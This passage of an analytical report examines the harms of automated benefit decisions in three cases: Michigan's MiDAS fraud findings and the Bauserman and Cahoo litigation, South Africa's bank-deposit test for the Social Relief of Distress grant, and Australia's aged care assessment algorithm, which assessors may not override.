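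The number of people the state wrongly accused is less clear. The Ford School's explainer gives a figure of about 40,000, but in May 2017 the agency used that number for everyone whose case was under review, whether or not the finding stood. By August the agency's count was 49,910 people, some with more than one case.

As with the Robodebt refunds, a person whose fraud finding was reversed could still have been overpaid. The Talent Investment Agency stated that in most reversed cases people had been overpaid but had not intended fraud. Reviewers overturned every finding based only on an unreturned questionnaire. They also overturned findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers were often slow to do. The 85% is therefore the share of accusations that the state could not support. A few of those people may have deliberately claimed too much, but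 the state had punished them all without evidence of intent.

### Would a human have prevented the errors?

The agency reversed 85% of the findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of those that had gone to an investigator. The two groups contained different cases, so the gap of 41 percentage points is not a reliable measure of the benefit of human judgement.

The Labor Department found that MiDAS had decided most of the fraud cases it examined automatically because the claimant had not returned the questionnaire. Reviewers later threw out all such findings. Suppose that s is the share of cases in a group in which nobody replied, and that reviewers reversed 40% of the remaining cases regardless of who had decided them. The group's reversal rate is then

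R = s + 0.4 × (1 − s).

R would be 85% if three quarters of the computer-only group had not replied, and 44% if only one in fifteen of the other group had not replied. These shares are invented, but they show that different reply rates could produce the whole gap even if investigators made no difference.

The figures could also understate how well investigators did. They include only cases that ended in a fraud penalty, so they leave out flagged claimants whom an investigator cleared. Investigators may also have received the harder cases. To measure their effect, the agency would have had to assign similar flagged cases at random to the computer or to an investigator and check all the results, including cases where the claimant was cleared.

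Even the division into two groups is doubtful. In the litigation, the agency estimated that only about 14.8% of the findings had potentially come from "auto-adjudication" as the claimants' lawyers used the term, but in its own published review it classed 64% as resolved by computer. Each case passed through several stages, and the software marked the ones it completed itself with the word "batch". A staff member might only have typed in a claimant's answers or clicked to record that none had arrived. An agency witness testified that an examiner had decided the case of Kristen Mendyk, one of the claimants who sued, but her file showed the last stages changing within seconds of each other, late in the evening, each marked "batch".

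When employees did decide, they used the same logic trees. Their involvement was nominal if they could not depart from the trees, and this helps explain why 44% of the findings involving employees also failed. In the interim review of those cases, averaged wages accounted for 72% of the reversals. Another 15% came from new information the agency got by contacting the claimant, which it could have done before making the accusation. In 7.5%, the agency had received the relevant information after its original decision but had not revisited the case.

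### Debts, bankruptcies and seized wages

The firmest statistics on harm concern money. WDET's *Levin* (2016) reports that, according to federal officials, the system flagged nearly 30,000 people in 2014 and 2015 and took or charged $57 million in fines, taxes and wages. In August 2017 the state was refunding $20.8 million. Most people whose findings were reversed got no refund because the agency had not yet collected anything from them. In the interim review, the agency owed a refund in only 13% of the reversed cases. People who were owed nothing were still harmed by the accusation and the threat of collection.

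Court records show that three of the five people who sued in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises*, a federal case against the contractors and several officials, had filed for bankruptcy. The agency had charged one of them, Patti Jo Cahoo, $7,095 for overpaid benefits and $28,380 in penalties. She testified that her lawyer raised the possibility of bankruptcy after she told him she might owe about $12,000, and that she then found the real amount on her credit report. In January 2017, the agency asked the bankruptcy court not to cancel the debt, arguing that she had committed fraud. About a month later, the agency's own reviewers decided that she had not.

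Her testimony supports the view that the debt helped push her into bankruptcy, although the records do not show what else she owed. The other two cases are harder to interpret. Mendyk lost $5,983.71 in wages and tax refunds between 2014 and 2016. During their bankruptcies, she and Cole both signed agreements admitting fraud, but Mendyk maintained that she had reported a wrong amount by mistake. The agency's bankruptcy staff had no procedure for checking whether a fraud finding was valid before passing a file to the state's lawyers.

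There is less evidence that fraud findings led people to lose their homes. Michelle Davison, another of the five, gave a homeless shelter as her address in December 2014, but the fraud finding against her came a month later, so it cannot be the reason she was there. The finding cost her a tax refund while she was in a precarious position, and she did not win her appeal until May 2017. In its reviews, the state counted reversals and refunds but not evictions, bankruptcies or damaged credit records.

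As with Robodebt, the evidence of distress is mostly testimony, which doesn't show how common the harm was. Theresa Martin, who had claimed benefits in 2013 while underemployed, told Northern Express that a bill for almost $9,000 arrived without warning. The agency later cleared her. Steve Gray, a law professor who ran a project helping unemployed workers, told Michigan Public (2015) that the computer's mistakes were ruining lives, though he accepted that computers are cheaper and more consistent than human adjudicators. In *Cahoo*, state officials asked the judge to exclude any damages for medical harm because the claimants had named no expert witnesses.

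### The Bauserman case

In December 2014 the agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910 for benefits he had received after leaving a job at Eaton Aeroquip. He protested online within the deadline, and the hearing office sent the matter back to the agency. The agency took his tax refund on 16 June 2015, before it had considered his evidence. On 30 September it declared its finding "null and void", and it later returned the money.

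By then he had filed a class action, on 9 September 2015, arguing that the agency had violated the Michigan constitution's guarantee of due process by taking people's property without meaningful notice or a chance to be heard. He sought compensation for that violation, so getting his refund back did not end the case.

The first dispute was over time limits. Anyone suing the state had to give notice within six months of the event that caused the claim. In 2017 the Court of Appeals held that the claimants were too late because the six months ran from the agency's original notice. The Michigan Supreme Court reversed this in 2019 for Bauserman and his co-plaintiff Teddy Broe. It held that the period starts when the state first takes a person's property, because that is when the harm occurs. A third plaintiff, Karl Williams, had missed the deadline even by this rule, and the court dismissed his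 claim.

The state then argued that the constitution gave no right to damages. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four of the Michigan Supreme Court's seven justices disagreed. They reasoned that a right without a remedy is only a hope, and that courts must provide one unless the constitution assigns that task elsewhere or another branch of government has supplied a remedy that protects the right at least as well. The ordinary appeal against a benefit decision fell short because it could not compensate people for how the agency had treated them. In dissent, Justice Viviano objected that only the legislature may create a right to sue for money. On his view, courts could still order the state to stop an unconstitutional practice, but the agency had stopped this one long before 2022.

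The state settled for $20 million three months after the ruling. The State of Michigan (2023) limited the awards to people with an automatic fraud finding who first lost money on or after 9 March 2015, exactly six months before Bauserman sued. Just over 3,000 people shared the fund, or roughly $6,700 each before legal fees. At the final hearing on 29 January 2024, the judge called the settlement a "100 percent settlement or better" for those the lawyers could represent, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024).

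The time to repayment therefore varied widely. Bauserman was cleared within four months of the seizure. Others waited for the mass reviews, which led to refunds in 2016 and 2017. Those reviews followed a separate federal lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, and pressure from the Labor Department. Compensation under the settlement was due by April 2024, about nine years after the earliest seizures it covered and more than ten years after MiDAS started. The settlement did not compensate people who had lost money before March 2015, although some of them had learned of the accusation only when their tax refund failed to arrive.

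## South Africa's automated vetting for the Social Relief of Distress grant

In South Africa, software decides every month whether millions of poor adults receive the Social Relief of Distress grant, whereas Robodebt and MiDAS were used to demand money back from people who had already received benefits. The grant pays R370 a month, about US$23, to people aged 18 to 59 with little or no income. The government introduced it in May 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Before then, the main state support for able-bodied adults was unemployment insurance, which in 2022 reached fewer than 1% of working-age people without a job.

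The grant has continued after the pandemic. About 8 million people now receive it, and the government has extended it to March 2028, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). The main check is a fixed rule that refuses anyone whose bank account received more than R624 in a month. In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), Judge Leonard Twala of the High Court in Pretoria declared this check and much of the surrounding procedure unconstitutional, and the government has appealed.

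### The monthly checks

*Systemic exclusion from a South African social assistance transfer* (Howson, Baduza and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the process. Howson, Baduza and their colleagues work for the Institute for Economic Justice, the think tank that brought the court case with the campaign group #PayTheGrants. They have a stake in the outcome, but their figures on applications and appeals come from the government.

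People apply on an English-only website, where they give a mobile number and answer questions about their income. The application stays open, and the South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) rechecks it every month. Its software searches for the applicant in the records of the Home Affairs department, the tax service, the unemployment insurance fund, the student aid scheme and the government payroll. It also uses bank data to compare the money paid into the applicant's account with the R624 limit.

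A separate algorithm gives some applicants a high risk score for fraud, and they must then prove their identity by facial recognition on a phone. SASSA has not explained how it calculates the score.

Anyone refused has 90 days to appeal, again online. The regulations assign appeals to a tribunal appointed by the minister, but they forbid evidence that was not in the original application, and the application form has no space to explain a deposit. Howson and colleagues write that, in practice, an appeal repeats the automated bank check, which is very unlikely to give a different result.

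### How a loan becomes income

Suppose a woman earns R300 in August from casual work and borrows R400 from a money lender to buy food. Her regular income, Y, is R300, but the deposits in her account, D, come to

D = 300 + 400 = R700.

The software refuses the grant whenever D is above 624, so it refuses her, though she would have passed if the lender had given her cash. It uses data from two months earlier, as the state's lawyer disclosed in court, so she loses the October grant because of the August loan. By then she has probably spent the R400 and still has to repay it.

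The test wrongly refuses people whose income is R624 or less but whose bank deposits are above R624. It wrongly passes people whose income is above R624 but whose deposits are R624 or less, such as someone who earns R1,000 in cash and banks none of it. This gives applicants a reason to keep their money out of banks.

The test can also count the same money twice. If a man earns R700 and transfers R650 to his partner for groceries, both fail, although they live on R350 each.

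Howson and colleagues asked people who had failed the bank test, but reported incomes below the limit, what the money in their accounts was for. Of the 230 transfers they classified, 175 were gifts, one-off help, loans or money meant for someone else, and only 31 were pay for work. One respondent's mother sewed clothes for church members and used her child's account to collect the payments. Another respondent received money from a sister to travel to a job interview.

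These answers show what kinds of deposits can be mistaken for income in the test, but they do not prove that any particular deposit caused a refusal. The researchers seldom knew the amounts. They also asked about deposits in the month of the refusal, because they learned of the two-month delay only after collecting the data.

Outdated records cause a different error. Someone whose unemployment insurance ended months ago may still be in the fund's database. A woman in North West province told the researchers that she took SASSA a labour department printout showing that her benefits had stopped, but staff "were not interested". The printout could not have helped her on appeal either, because of the ban on new evidence.

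In 2021, a report by a university research unit and a Treasury team found that the unemployment data were one to two years old, and suggested that the system was wrongly rejecting 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, or 35%. At the appeal hearing in August 2026, the campaigners cited a database error rate of 33% (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). If that figure also dates from 2021, it is a poor estimate of the current error rate, because the bank test has since become the main check and SASSA says it now updates the databases more often.

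### Who is shut out by an online-only procedure

Applicants for South Africa's other social grants can go to a SASSA office, describe their finances and bring documents. For this grant, SASSA staff send people back to the website. One woman whose grant had stopped was told to go to the tax service instead. The queue there was long and she had not eaten. She had only R40, which she needed for transport, so she went home.

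In 2023, 21.4% of South African households had no internet access, and fewer than 9% mainly spoke English at home. People can apply with a borrowed phone, but they often need continued access to it to get paid, because SASSA sends later requests to the number on the application. Applicants who have lost that number can miss a request to confirm their identity. Since 2024, SASSA has been able to cancel payments to people it considers untraceable after 90 days.

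Howson and colleagues surveyed 900 people who were living in poverty and had missed at least one payment between December 2023 and February 2024. Among eligible respondents, 86% of applicants owned a smartphone, compared with 62% of non-applicants. Holders of the older green identity book, which lacks the digital records that facial recognition needs, made up 36% of eligible applicants who were declined and 27% of those approved. Women were also overrepresented among the declined. The researchers suspect that the bank test sometimes counts child support grants and maintenance payments as the mother's income.

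These comparisons do not control for other differences, such as education or where people live. The survey probably understates the effect of digital exclusion, because most people responded online.

### Refusals and appeals

The official figures show how few refusals are reversed.

| Measure | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants assessed in a month | July 2024 | 17.1 million |
| Applicants approved, monthly average | April to July 2024 | 8.6 million |
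| Payments made | August 2024 | 7.5 million |
| Appeals lodged | 2023/24 financial year | 10 million |
| Appeals that succeeded (2%) | 2023/24 financial year | about 200,000 |

SASSA therefore refuses roughly 8.5 million applicants a month. The 10 million appeals came from a smaller number of people, since someone refused every month can appeal every month. Between June and October 2022, the first months of the bank test, every appeal against a deposit-based refusal failed.

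Officials presented the 98% failure rate of appeals as an achievement, saying that better checks had kept out people who did not qualify and that most appellants now realised that "even appealing may not yield positive results". But a low success rate is evidence of accurate vetting only if the appeal process can detect errors. The woman with the R400 loan would lose every appeal because nobody would ask her where the money came from.

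Some accounts overstate how much the software reduced the number of recipients. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) attributes a fall from 16 million recipients to 5.6 million in 2022 to the digital application process. The 16 million figure appears in Twala's judgment, but according to Howson and colleagues the grant had only 3.1 million recipients at the end of 2020. Approvals did drop from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022, but that was when the government imposed an income limit of R350 on all applicants and made everyone reapply. The bank test did not start until June.

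### Hunger and distress among those refused

In the survey, 72% of the people who met the criteria agreed that they did not have enough to eat, and 88% agreed that they were struggling financially. Among people whose income was too high to qualify, the figures were 52% and 74%.

The researchers also interviewed 58 people. Many had stopped appealing or even checking their status, and described the grant as a matter of luck. A man who believed he had been wrongly declined said he had thought of suicide. Several parents said they were now living on grants meant for their children.

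Everyone in the survey was already poor and had missed at least one payment, so it cannot show how much of the hunger the refusals caused. But R370 would more than double the income of someone living on R300, and in a 2021 government assessment 93% of recipients had spent the grant on food. Losing it would very probably mean less to eat, though the size of the effect is unknown.

### The algorithm, the threshold and the budget

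The researchers judged that an average of 76% of the people surveyed were eligible in a given month. They deliberately sought out people who had gone without the grant, so this figure is not the error rate of the whole system. It also relies on respondents' own reports of their incomes.

The income limit excluded most of the other 24%. The government set it at R624 in August 2022 to match the food poverty line, the monthly cost of the food an adult needs, and has not raised it since. By March 2026 the line had risen to R855, according to the Institute for Economic Justice's *Draft amendments to the Social Relief of Distress grant regulations* (2026). Someone with a regular wage of R700 cannot afford enough food, but the software applies the rule correctly when it refuses them, so more accurate data would not help.

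The budget also limits how many people can receive the grant. Several studies estimated that 16 to 17 million people were eligible in 2022, and the minister for social development said 18.3 million had incomes below the threshold. During the survey period, the Treasury provided enough money for 8.5 million. Even if the software had correctly approved the 16.7 million people a government-appointed panel estimated were eligible, the money would have covered only about half of them.

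The regulations allow SASSA to stop paying when the money runs out, but it has never had to. In GroundUp's *R4.8-billion meant for social grants goes unspent*, officials report underspending of R3.1 billion on this grant in 2025/26, linked to beneficiaries who had not been paid. That equals about 8.4 million monthly payments, which SASSA still owes.

If the 2022 estimates still held, roughly 9 million eligible people were therefore going without the grant in 2024. Some had never applied, some had failed the checks, and others had been approved but not paid. No published figure shows what share of them the bank test excluded.

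### What the High Court decided

The regulations excluded applicants receiving "income or financial support" above the limit but did not define either term. SASSA took them to cover any money entering an account. On 23 January 2025, Twala held that income means money received regularly from work, business or investments, and that financial support means other regular payments that benefit the recipient and to which they have a legal right. Under these definitions, the woman in the example has an income of R300 and qualifies.

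His reasoning starts from the constitution, which gives people who cannot support themselves a right to social assistance and requires the state to provide it. The state still has that duty even if a person's sister helps with the groceries.

The judge accepted that such a large programme needs protection against fraud. But the bank test could not account for why someone had received a deposit, and it did not allow for people who share an account or have none. He called the test unfair and unreasonable, and found that it violated the rights to equality and social security. He also struck down the database checks, because both sides agreed that the records were unreliable and that the government was responsible for updating them.

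The state conceded that the appeal procedure was too narrow. Twala allowed appellants to submit new evidence by deleting the word "not" from the rule that they "may not submit" it, and let people apply at SASSA's offices too. He kept the application questions about gifts and donations, because officials could ask about such money without counting it as income. He also declared the income limit, the size of the grant and the budget cap invalid, and gave the government four months to produce a plan for raising the grant and the limit.

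Twala also found that the government kept the bank test in order to pay fewer people. The government budgeted for fewer people than it believed were eligible, which supports his finding but doesn't prove why officials chose this check. SASSA knew early on that the test could not tell regular income from other deposits, but preferred it because it considered the test cheaper, faster and more accurate than the alternatives. The finding that the test was unreasonable does not depend on the government's motive.

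### The government's defence and the appeal

The Treasury argues that no other method proves individual income as reliably as the bank test, and that without it the state would pay people who do not need the grant. It also told the High Court that excluding gifts and loans from income would be very expensive. The judgment gives the Treasury's figure as an increase of up to R60 billion a year in some places and as a total of R60 billion in another. The total is more plausible, because an extra R60 billion would pay for another 13.5 million people, far more than SASSA refuses each month.

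The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. According to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*, the Treasury estimated that the changes campaigners want would cost R93 billion to R139 billion a year, depending on how far the grant and the income limit rise. The Treasury said the country could not afford this and that Twala had intruded on the government's power to decide spending. The estimate supports the case against a larger grant and a higher limit, but it has little bearing on whether a loan is income.

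The campaigners' lawyer replied that his clients wanted modest increases closer to inflation. The R20 rise in 2024 had cost about R2 billion, less than 1% of spending on social grants. He argued that if the government needed to limit the number of recipients, it should change the criteria openly.

SASSA's lawyer said about 15 million people were on the system and that human processing would cause "administrative paralysis". He admitted that old records could wrongly exclude people, but said they could appeal and have the information corrected. Yet in March 2026 the Institute for Economic Justice still listed the ban on new evidence among the problems the government had not fixed. Letting people explain a disputed deposit would require far less staff time than processing every application by hand, although with millions of refusals a month it would still require a lot.

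The judges asked why people too poor to buy a phone could not get help at a SASSA office. The government pointed to self-help kiosks, call centres and outreach programmes.

Damons reports that the court had still not ruled by 25 November 2026. The government has drafted a permanent basic income policy to replace the grant, but at the Treasury's insistence it is waiting for the judgment before seeking further approval. The social development department hopes to submit the policy to Cabinet by the end of March 2027.

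## Australia's home care algorithm that assessors may not overrule

Unlike applicants for South Africa's grant, who may never speak to an official about their case, older Australians who need help at home meet a trained assessor. The assessor may spend up to three hours with someone whose needs are complex, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. Software then sets the person's funding. Since 1 November 2025, neither the assessor nor the official who issues the decision has had the power to change that result.

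The Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) is software that uses a long questionnaire and algorithms to control access to Support at Home. This federal programme pays for nursing, personal care, meals, transport and similar services so that people can keep living at home. The funding algorithm combines fixed rules with a statistical score. People collect the facts and issue the decision, but they have only a nominal role in setting the funding level.

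### One assessment, step by step

Staff would first triage a request from, say, an 84-year-old woman who lives alone and has started having falls. An assessor would then visit or phone her. The *Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) overview* (Department of Health and Aged Care, 2023) lists the questionnaire's 13 sections, which cover topics including her medical conditions, daily functioning, memory, mood, home safety and any family carer. The *Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) user guide* (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, 2026) sets out what assessors must consider and record. It distinguishes clinical from non-clinical assessors because some questions need clinical involvement.

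The questions include 11 validated scales, which are standard tests that researchers have checked against other evidence. Assessors use many of them only when a person meets set criteria. For example, a woman who seems forgetful might take the General Practitioner Assessment of Cognition. Other scales measure mobility, depression and incontinence. The Department of Health and Aged Care's *Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) live trial final report* (2024) also lists an index of social support and a cognitive test for Indigenous Australians.

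The algorithm then works through three layers, according to papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom of information law. It considers what the woman can do for herself, then how well the help she already has meets her needs. Finally, it checks for "compounding factors" that make her situation more complex than other people's with the same abilities and help. It then places her in one of eight Support at Home levels or in the separate Commonwealth Home Support Programme, or classifies her as ineligible for ongoing help. A different algorithm assigns her a priority category, which affects how long she waits for the money.

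The assessor also records her goals and recommends services in a support plan. If the software gives her level 5, the assessor has to accept it. The file then goes to an assessment delegate, an official with legal authority to approve services and set the level. At a Senate hearing, Julia Atkinson of the health department confirmed that the delegate may not override the algorithm's classification. When David Pocock asked what the delegate was for, she described the role as a check, The Medical Republic reports. If someone finds a mistake in the record, the delegate can ask for a correction, but only within 42 days of the decision, according to the department's papers.

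Annual budgets for the eight levels ranged from $10,731 at level 1 to $78,106 at level 8 in March 2026, according to Best Aged Care Australia (2026), so neighbouring levels were about $9,600 apart on average. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Funding for Support at Home* states that the government pays the budget in quarterly instalments and deducts 10% for care management. That leaves $9,658 a year for services at level 1 and about $70,300 at level 8. Rates rose in October 2026 to cover a pay rise for nurses. The department's *Support at Home program* (2026) also lists three short-term classifications, including one for people with three months or less to live.

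### What outsiders can see of the algorithm

The department insists that the IAT is not artificial intelligence. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks 'AI' v 'algorithm' rather than answer the question* reports that the department points to section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025, which sets out the criteria for each level. But the Rules contain only the first two layers, and the third consists of regression equations, a form of statistical scoring.

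An official explained this in an email of 19 October 2025, less than two weeks before the launch. The email was about the Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendation that experts be able to examine such algorithms. The official thought experts would be able to do so because the algorithm "is not a black box model", and noted that the government had also left the equations out of the rules for funding residential care.

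A year later, the Commonwealth Ombudsman called the tool a "technological black box". Both descriptions are defensible. A regression equation, unlike many learned models, can be worked through by hand, but nobody outside the department can check a result without the weights. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026. The Ombudsman welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use the material to reproduce an assessment, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The policy scholar Laura Davy had asked for more in *How computers decide who gets care*, arguing that the government should publish the scoring logic and reveal who designed it, since funding rules are public documents.

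The algorithm's scores are based on experts' estimates of how much support people would need, given their answers to the assessment, as Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* explains. No study has measured how well these assessments predict the services people go on to use or what happens to them. The article also raises the possibility that funding is systematically lower than experts would recommend.

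The same article objects that each of the 11 scales has its own error rate and that these errors compound. If each scale were wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error in a full set would be

1 − 0.95¹¹ ≈ 43%.

This overstates the problem. Most people take only some of the scales, and for someone who takes four, the figure falls to about 19%. One wrong score may also leave the funding level unchanged. Errors do the most damage to people close to a boundary between funding levels, where a single point could be worth thousands of dollars a year.

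### What the 2023 trial tested

In April 2023 the department began a three-month trial of the questionnaire, mainly to collect data for a new classification system. The department aimed to cover about a fifth of all assessments, and assessors completed 22,002.

Assessors tried out the tool's questions in this 2023 trial, but the trial did not use the final algorithm to set anyone's funding. This is why later accounts seem to contradict each other. The department cites the trial as evidence that the tool was well tested, whereas Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that Senate hearings revealed the algorithm was never trialled before its launch.

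The department hired Taylor Fry, a consultancy, to review the trial data, and its report is among the released papers. Taylor Fry considered whether the data were complete, reliable and free of bias, but did not review the models that the department built from them. It found that under 3% of participants, at most about 660 people, had taken each of the depression scale and the two incontinence scales. Taylor Fry thought this was probably because few people met the criteria. Even so, any weight that analysts gave to severe incontinence or depression would rest on a small group. Assessors very rarely used the cognitive tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them to.

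The consultants judged the data mainly as a basis for a system that would run "alongside funding assessments rather than determine funding directly" in 2024–25. They thought it prudent to run such a system for a period before it affected anyone's money. They said it was outside their scope to judge whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker, and they urged the department to validate the data further.

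The department told the Ombudsman that it had used further data, from more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, to change the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Rintoul's *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* reports that officials have also acknowledged that they did not consult anyone on the final algorithm and that nobody had audited it.

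### How the override disappeared

For much of 2025, assessors had reason to expect that they could override the tool. HelloCare (2025) reports that a guide issued to them in May let them accept or adjust the tool's results and add their own recommendations, and that the software had buttons for doing so.

The released papers document the change of course in October. On 14 October, Rachel Blackwood, who ran the department's assessment branch, circulated a summary of the law. Delegates set a person's level under section 78 of the Aged Care Act 2024 and must follow the criteria, methods or procedures in the Rules. On 19 and 20 October, officials were still discussing example scenarios for the guidance. The department blacked out large parts of these emails, including passages covered by legal privilege, so the detailed legal reasoning is not public. According to the petition *End algorithm-only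 aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, other emails show that the department warned the aged care minister, Sam Rae, three days before the launch that assessors would have no power to override the tool.

The new assessment manual came out on 31 October, the day before the programme began. It lets assessors override the algorithm only to recommend residential care or a short-term service, such as restorative, end-of-life or transition care. They may not override it to move someone from level 3 to level 4.

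Officials phoned the assessment organisations that day with a script that described the change as a clarification based on "clear legal guidance", but also described the permitted circumstances as "now limited". The manual removed the part of the May guide's override that mattered most to people who wanted to stay at home. The override button remained in the software, but assessors who pressed it had to give a reason, and the department planned to monitor its use and raise any misuse with the assessor's organisation.

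According to a list of prepared answers to likely complaints, assessors could not override the result for First Nations people and were advised to use culturally appropriate scales instead. One such scale, the Kimberley Indigenous Cognitive Assessment, was among the tests that assessors had rarely used in the first half of the trial.

The legal argument is serious, because if the Rules prescribe the criteria for each level, a delegate who approves a different level acts without authority. The law requires officials to follow this algorithm, unlike Robodebt's averaging, which had no legal basis. But the government wrote the Rules and could probably have allowed exceptions before the programme started.

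### What 989 requests for review can show

Anyone unhappy with their level has 28 days to ask the department in writing to reconsider it. People made 989 such requests in the about seven months to early June 2026, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25, so the monthly rate rose roughly tenfold. Liao gives outcomes for the 606 requests the department had finalised.

| Outcome | Requests | Share of 606 |
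|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn | 215 | 35% |
| Varied or set aside | 132 | 22% |
| No legal standing | 102 | 17% |
| Affirmed | 92 | 15% |
| Not accounted for | 65 | 11% |

The error rate these figures suggest depends on the denominator. The department changed the decision in 22% of finalised cases, and in 59% of the 224 cases where it either affirmed or changed the decision. As a share of everyone assessed, the changed decisions would be tiny. If assessments continued at the 2024–25 pace of about 200,000 a year, about 117,000 people were assessed in those seven months, and fewer than 1% asked for a review.

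As with the MiDAS appeals, the people who ask for a review are not typical of everyone assessed. Many people who need home care are frail or have dementia, and may not manage a written request within 28 days. Withdrawals are also hard to interpret, because the assessor may have already fixed the record or the person may have given up.

The review can also fail to fix the problem critics complain about most. Reviewers probably have to apply the same Rules as the delegate. If so, they can correct a wrong answer in the questionnaire but must affirm a level that follows from correct answers, even if it leaves someone without enough care.

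The jump from 170 requests also does not prove that decisions became less accurate. The programme was new and controversial, and more people may have heard that they could object. Some disagreements may also have become requests for review because assessors could not settle them by adjusting the result before the decision went out.

The department's explanation is that assessors sometimes enter the wrong information, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. That could be true of many of the 132 changed decisions, but no published figures show how many resulted from faulty inputs and how many from faulty rules. To find the error rate, clinicians would have to assess a random sample of people without seeing the algorithm's result. Two clinicians would need to assess each person, because some of the difference between clinicians' results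 and the algorithm's would come from clinicians disagreeing with each other.

### What the Ombudsman found

The Ombudsman announced an investigation in April 2026. The Human Rights and Age Discrimination Commissioners supported it in the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026), and called for human oversight, transparency and accessible review. But MND Australia, a charity for people with motor neurone disease, which causes gradual paralysis, warned in *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) that an inquiry into complaints could miss the central issue, the algorithm itself.

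The report of 26 October found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. Assessors had no legal authority to replace a result, even one they considered clinically inappropriate, and public information did not adequately explain how answers led to results. The Ombudsman also found that the department had not followed two of the Robodebt commission's recommendations, one on explaining automated decisions and the other on auditing them.

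MND Australia's warning proved largely right. The investigation's findings concern how the department runs the system, and they would hold even if the algorithm were usually accurate. They are good evidence that people lack a remedy when the algorithm fails. The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong.

The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's best interests. The department only "noted" this recommendation and pointed to a narrower procedure for complex cases.

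### Consistency and the override bill

The government defends the algorithm mainly as fair. The department says it gives the same funding to people with similar characteristics and needs, and that standard rules are the way to share out a limited budget. *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that Rae defended the reforms when the independent MP Monique Ryan asked in Parliament whether they were "just 'robo aged care'". In March he said the tool was "doing a good job".

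Suppose 100 people give identical answers to the questionnaire, and a panel of clinicians who visited them would put 60 at level 4, 20 at level 3 and 20 at level 5. The algorithm puts all 100 at level 4. This is consistent and the best single guess, but the 20 people the panel would put at level 5 get about $9,600 a year less than the panel thinks they need, because the panel noticed something about them that the questionnaire does not record.

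An override would help if assessors could pick out those 20. But assessors meet the client and never see the people waiting in the queue, so they might be too generous. If they moved 40 people up and none down, the cost would rise by $384,000 a year, and half of that would go to people whom the panel would have left at level 4 or below. With a fixed budget, somebody else would wait longer. This is a stronger reason to require evidence for each override and check how assessors use overrides than to ban them, particularly as the software already prompts assessors for a reason and the department already monitors use of the button.

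Senator Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokesperson on aged care, introduced a bill to restore the override. It would let qualified assessors change a result they consider wrong in their clinical judgement, and would require decision notices to explain how the tool was used. Anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 could have a new assessment if they believe the algorithm got their case wrong. The Senate has passed the bill, but the government is blocking it in the House of Representatives, according to the petition.

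The government has made smaller changes. In June 2026 it changed the procedure for correcting errors in assessments, which HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026) describes as inadequate. It then added a way to escalate complex cases in which the funding does not seem to match a person's needs. Assessors can change the information entered into the system, but the algorithm still sets the level. The Older Persons Advocacy Network called this "a sensible approach" but asked for independent advocates to be involved and for clearer rights of appeal.

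A review route for exceptional circumstances should open in January 2027. The government has also announced an independent review of both the funding and the priority algorithms, with a report planned for the first half of 2027. The independent review could measure accuracy, which the Ombudsman did not. The January route will help people only if reviewers can set a different level, which they could not do if section 81-10 bound them as it binds the delegate.

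### Queues, fees and wrong levels

The queues for home care are older than the algorithm, although critics often blame it for everything that has gone wrong in the system. In October 2025, the month before the launch, about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment, for an average of 53.5 days, according to the audit office (ANAO) report *Aged care single assessment system*. The Senate committee report *Aged care service delivery* put the number waiting for either an assessment or a care package before the launch at more than 200,000 and urged the government to end the rationing of packages. The petition cites a finding by the television programme Four Corners that more than 4,800 people died in 2024–25 while waiting for care that assessors had already said they needed.

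The change of system itself caused some delay. Assessors had to restart many assessments that were in progress on 1 November 2025, including comprehensive ones that were waiting only for a delegate's decision, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *My Aged Care assessor portal user guide 6* (2026).

The priority algorithm affects waiting more directly. The budget determines the length of the queue, but the algorithm helps decide each person's place in it. HelloCare reports that a 91-year-old man in Melbourne died during a ten-month wait that followed from the algorithm's result. A higher category would have brought his care forward, though someone else would probably have waited longer, and the report does not establish that earlier care would have prolonged his life. The evidence of a fault is stronger for motor neurone disease, where the tool repeatedly failed to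 identify fast-deteriorating cases as urgent. In June 2026 the government created a separate priority pathway for these cases.

Letting assessors override the algorithm would not change the fees. People contribute to the cost of some services, so even someone at the right level may go without help they cannot afford. The Parliament of Australia's *Support at Home Program* sets out the terms of reference for a Senate inquiry into the programme, which is examining prices and the adequacy of hardship assistance. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Our submission to the Support at Home Senate inquiry* identifies design flaws that undermine the programme's purpose and makes 19 recommendations.

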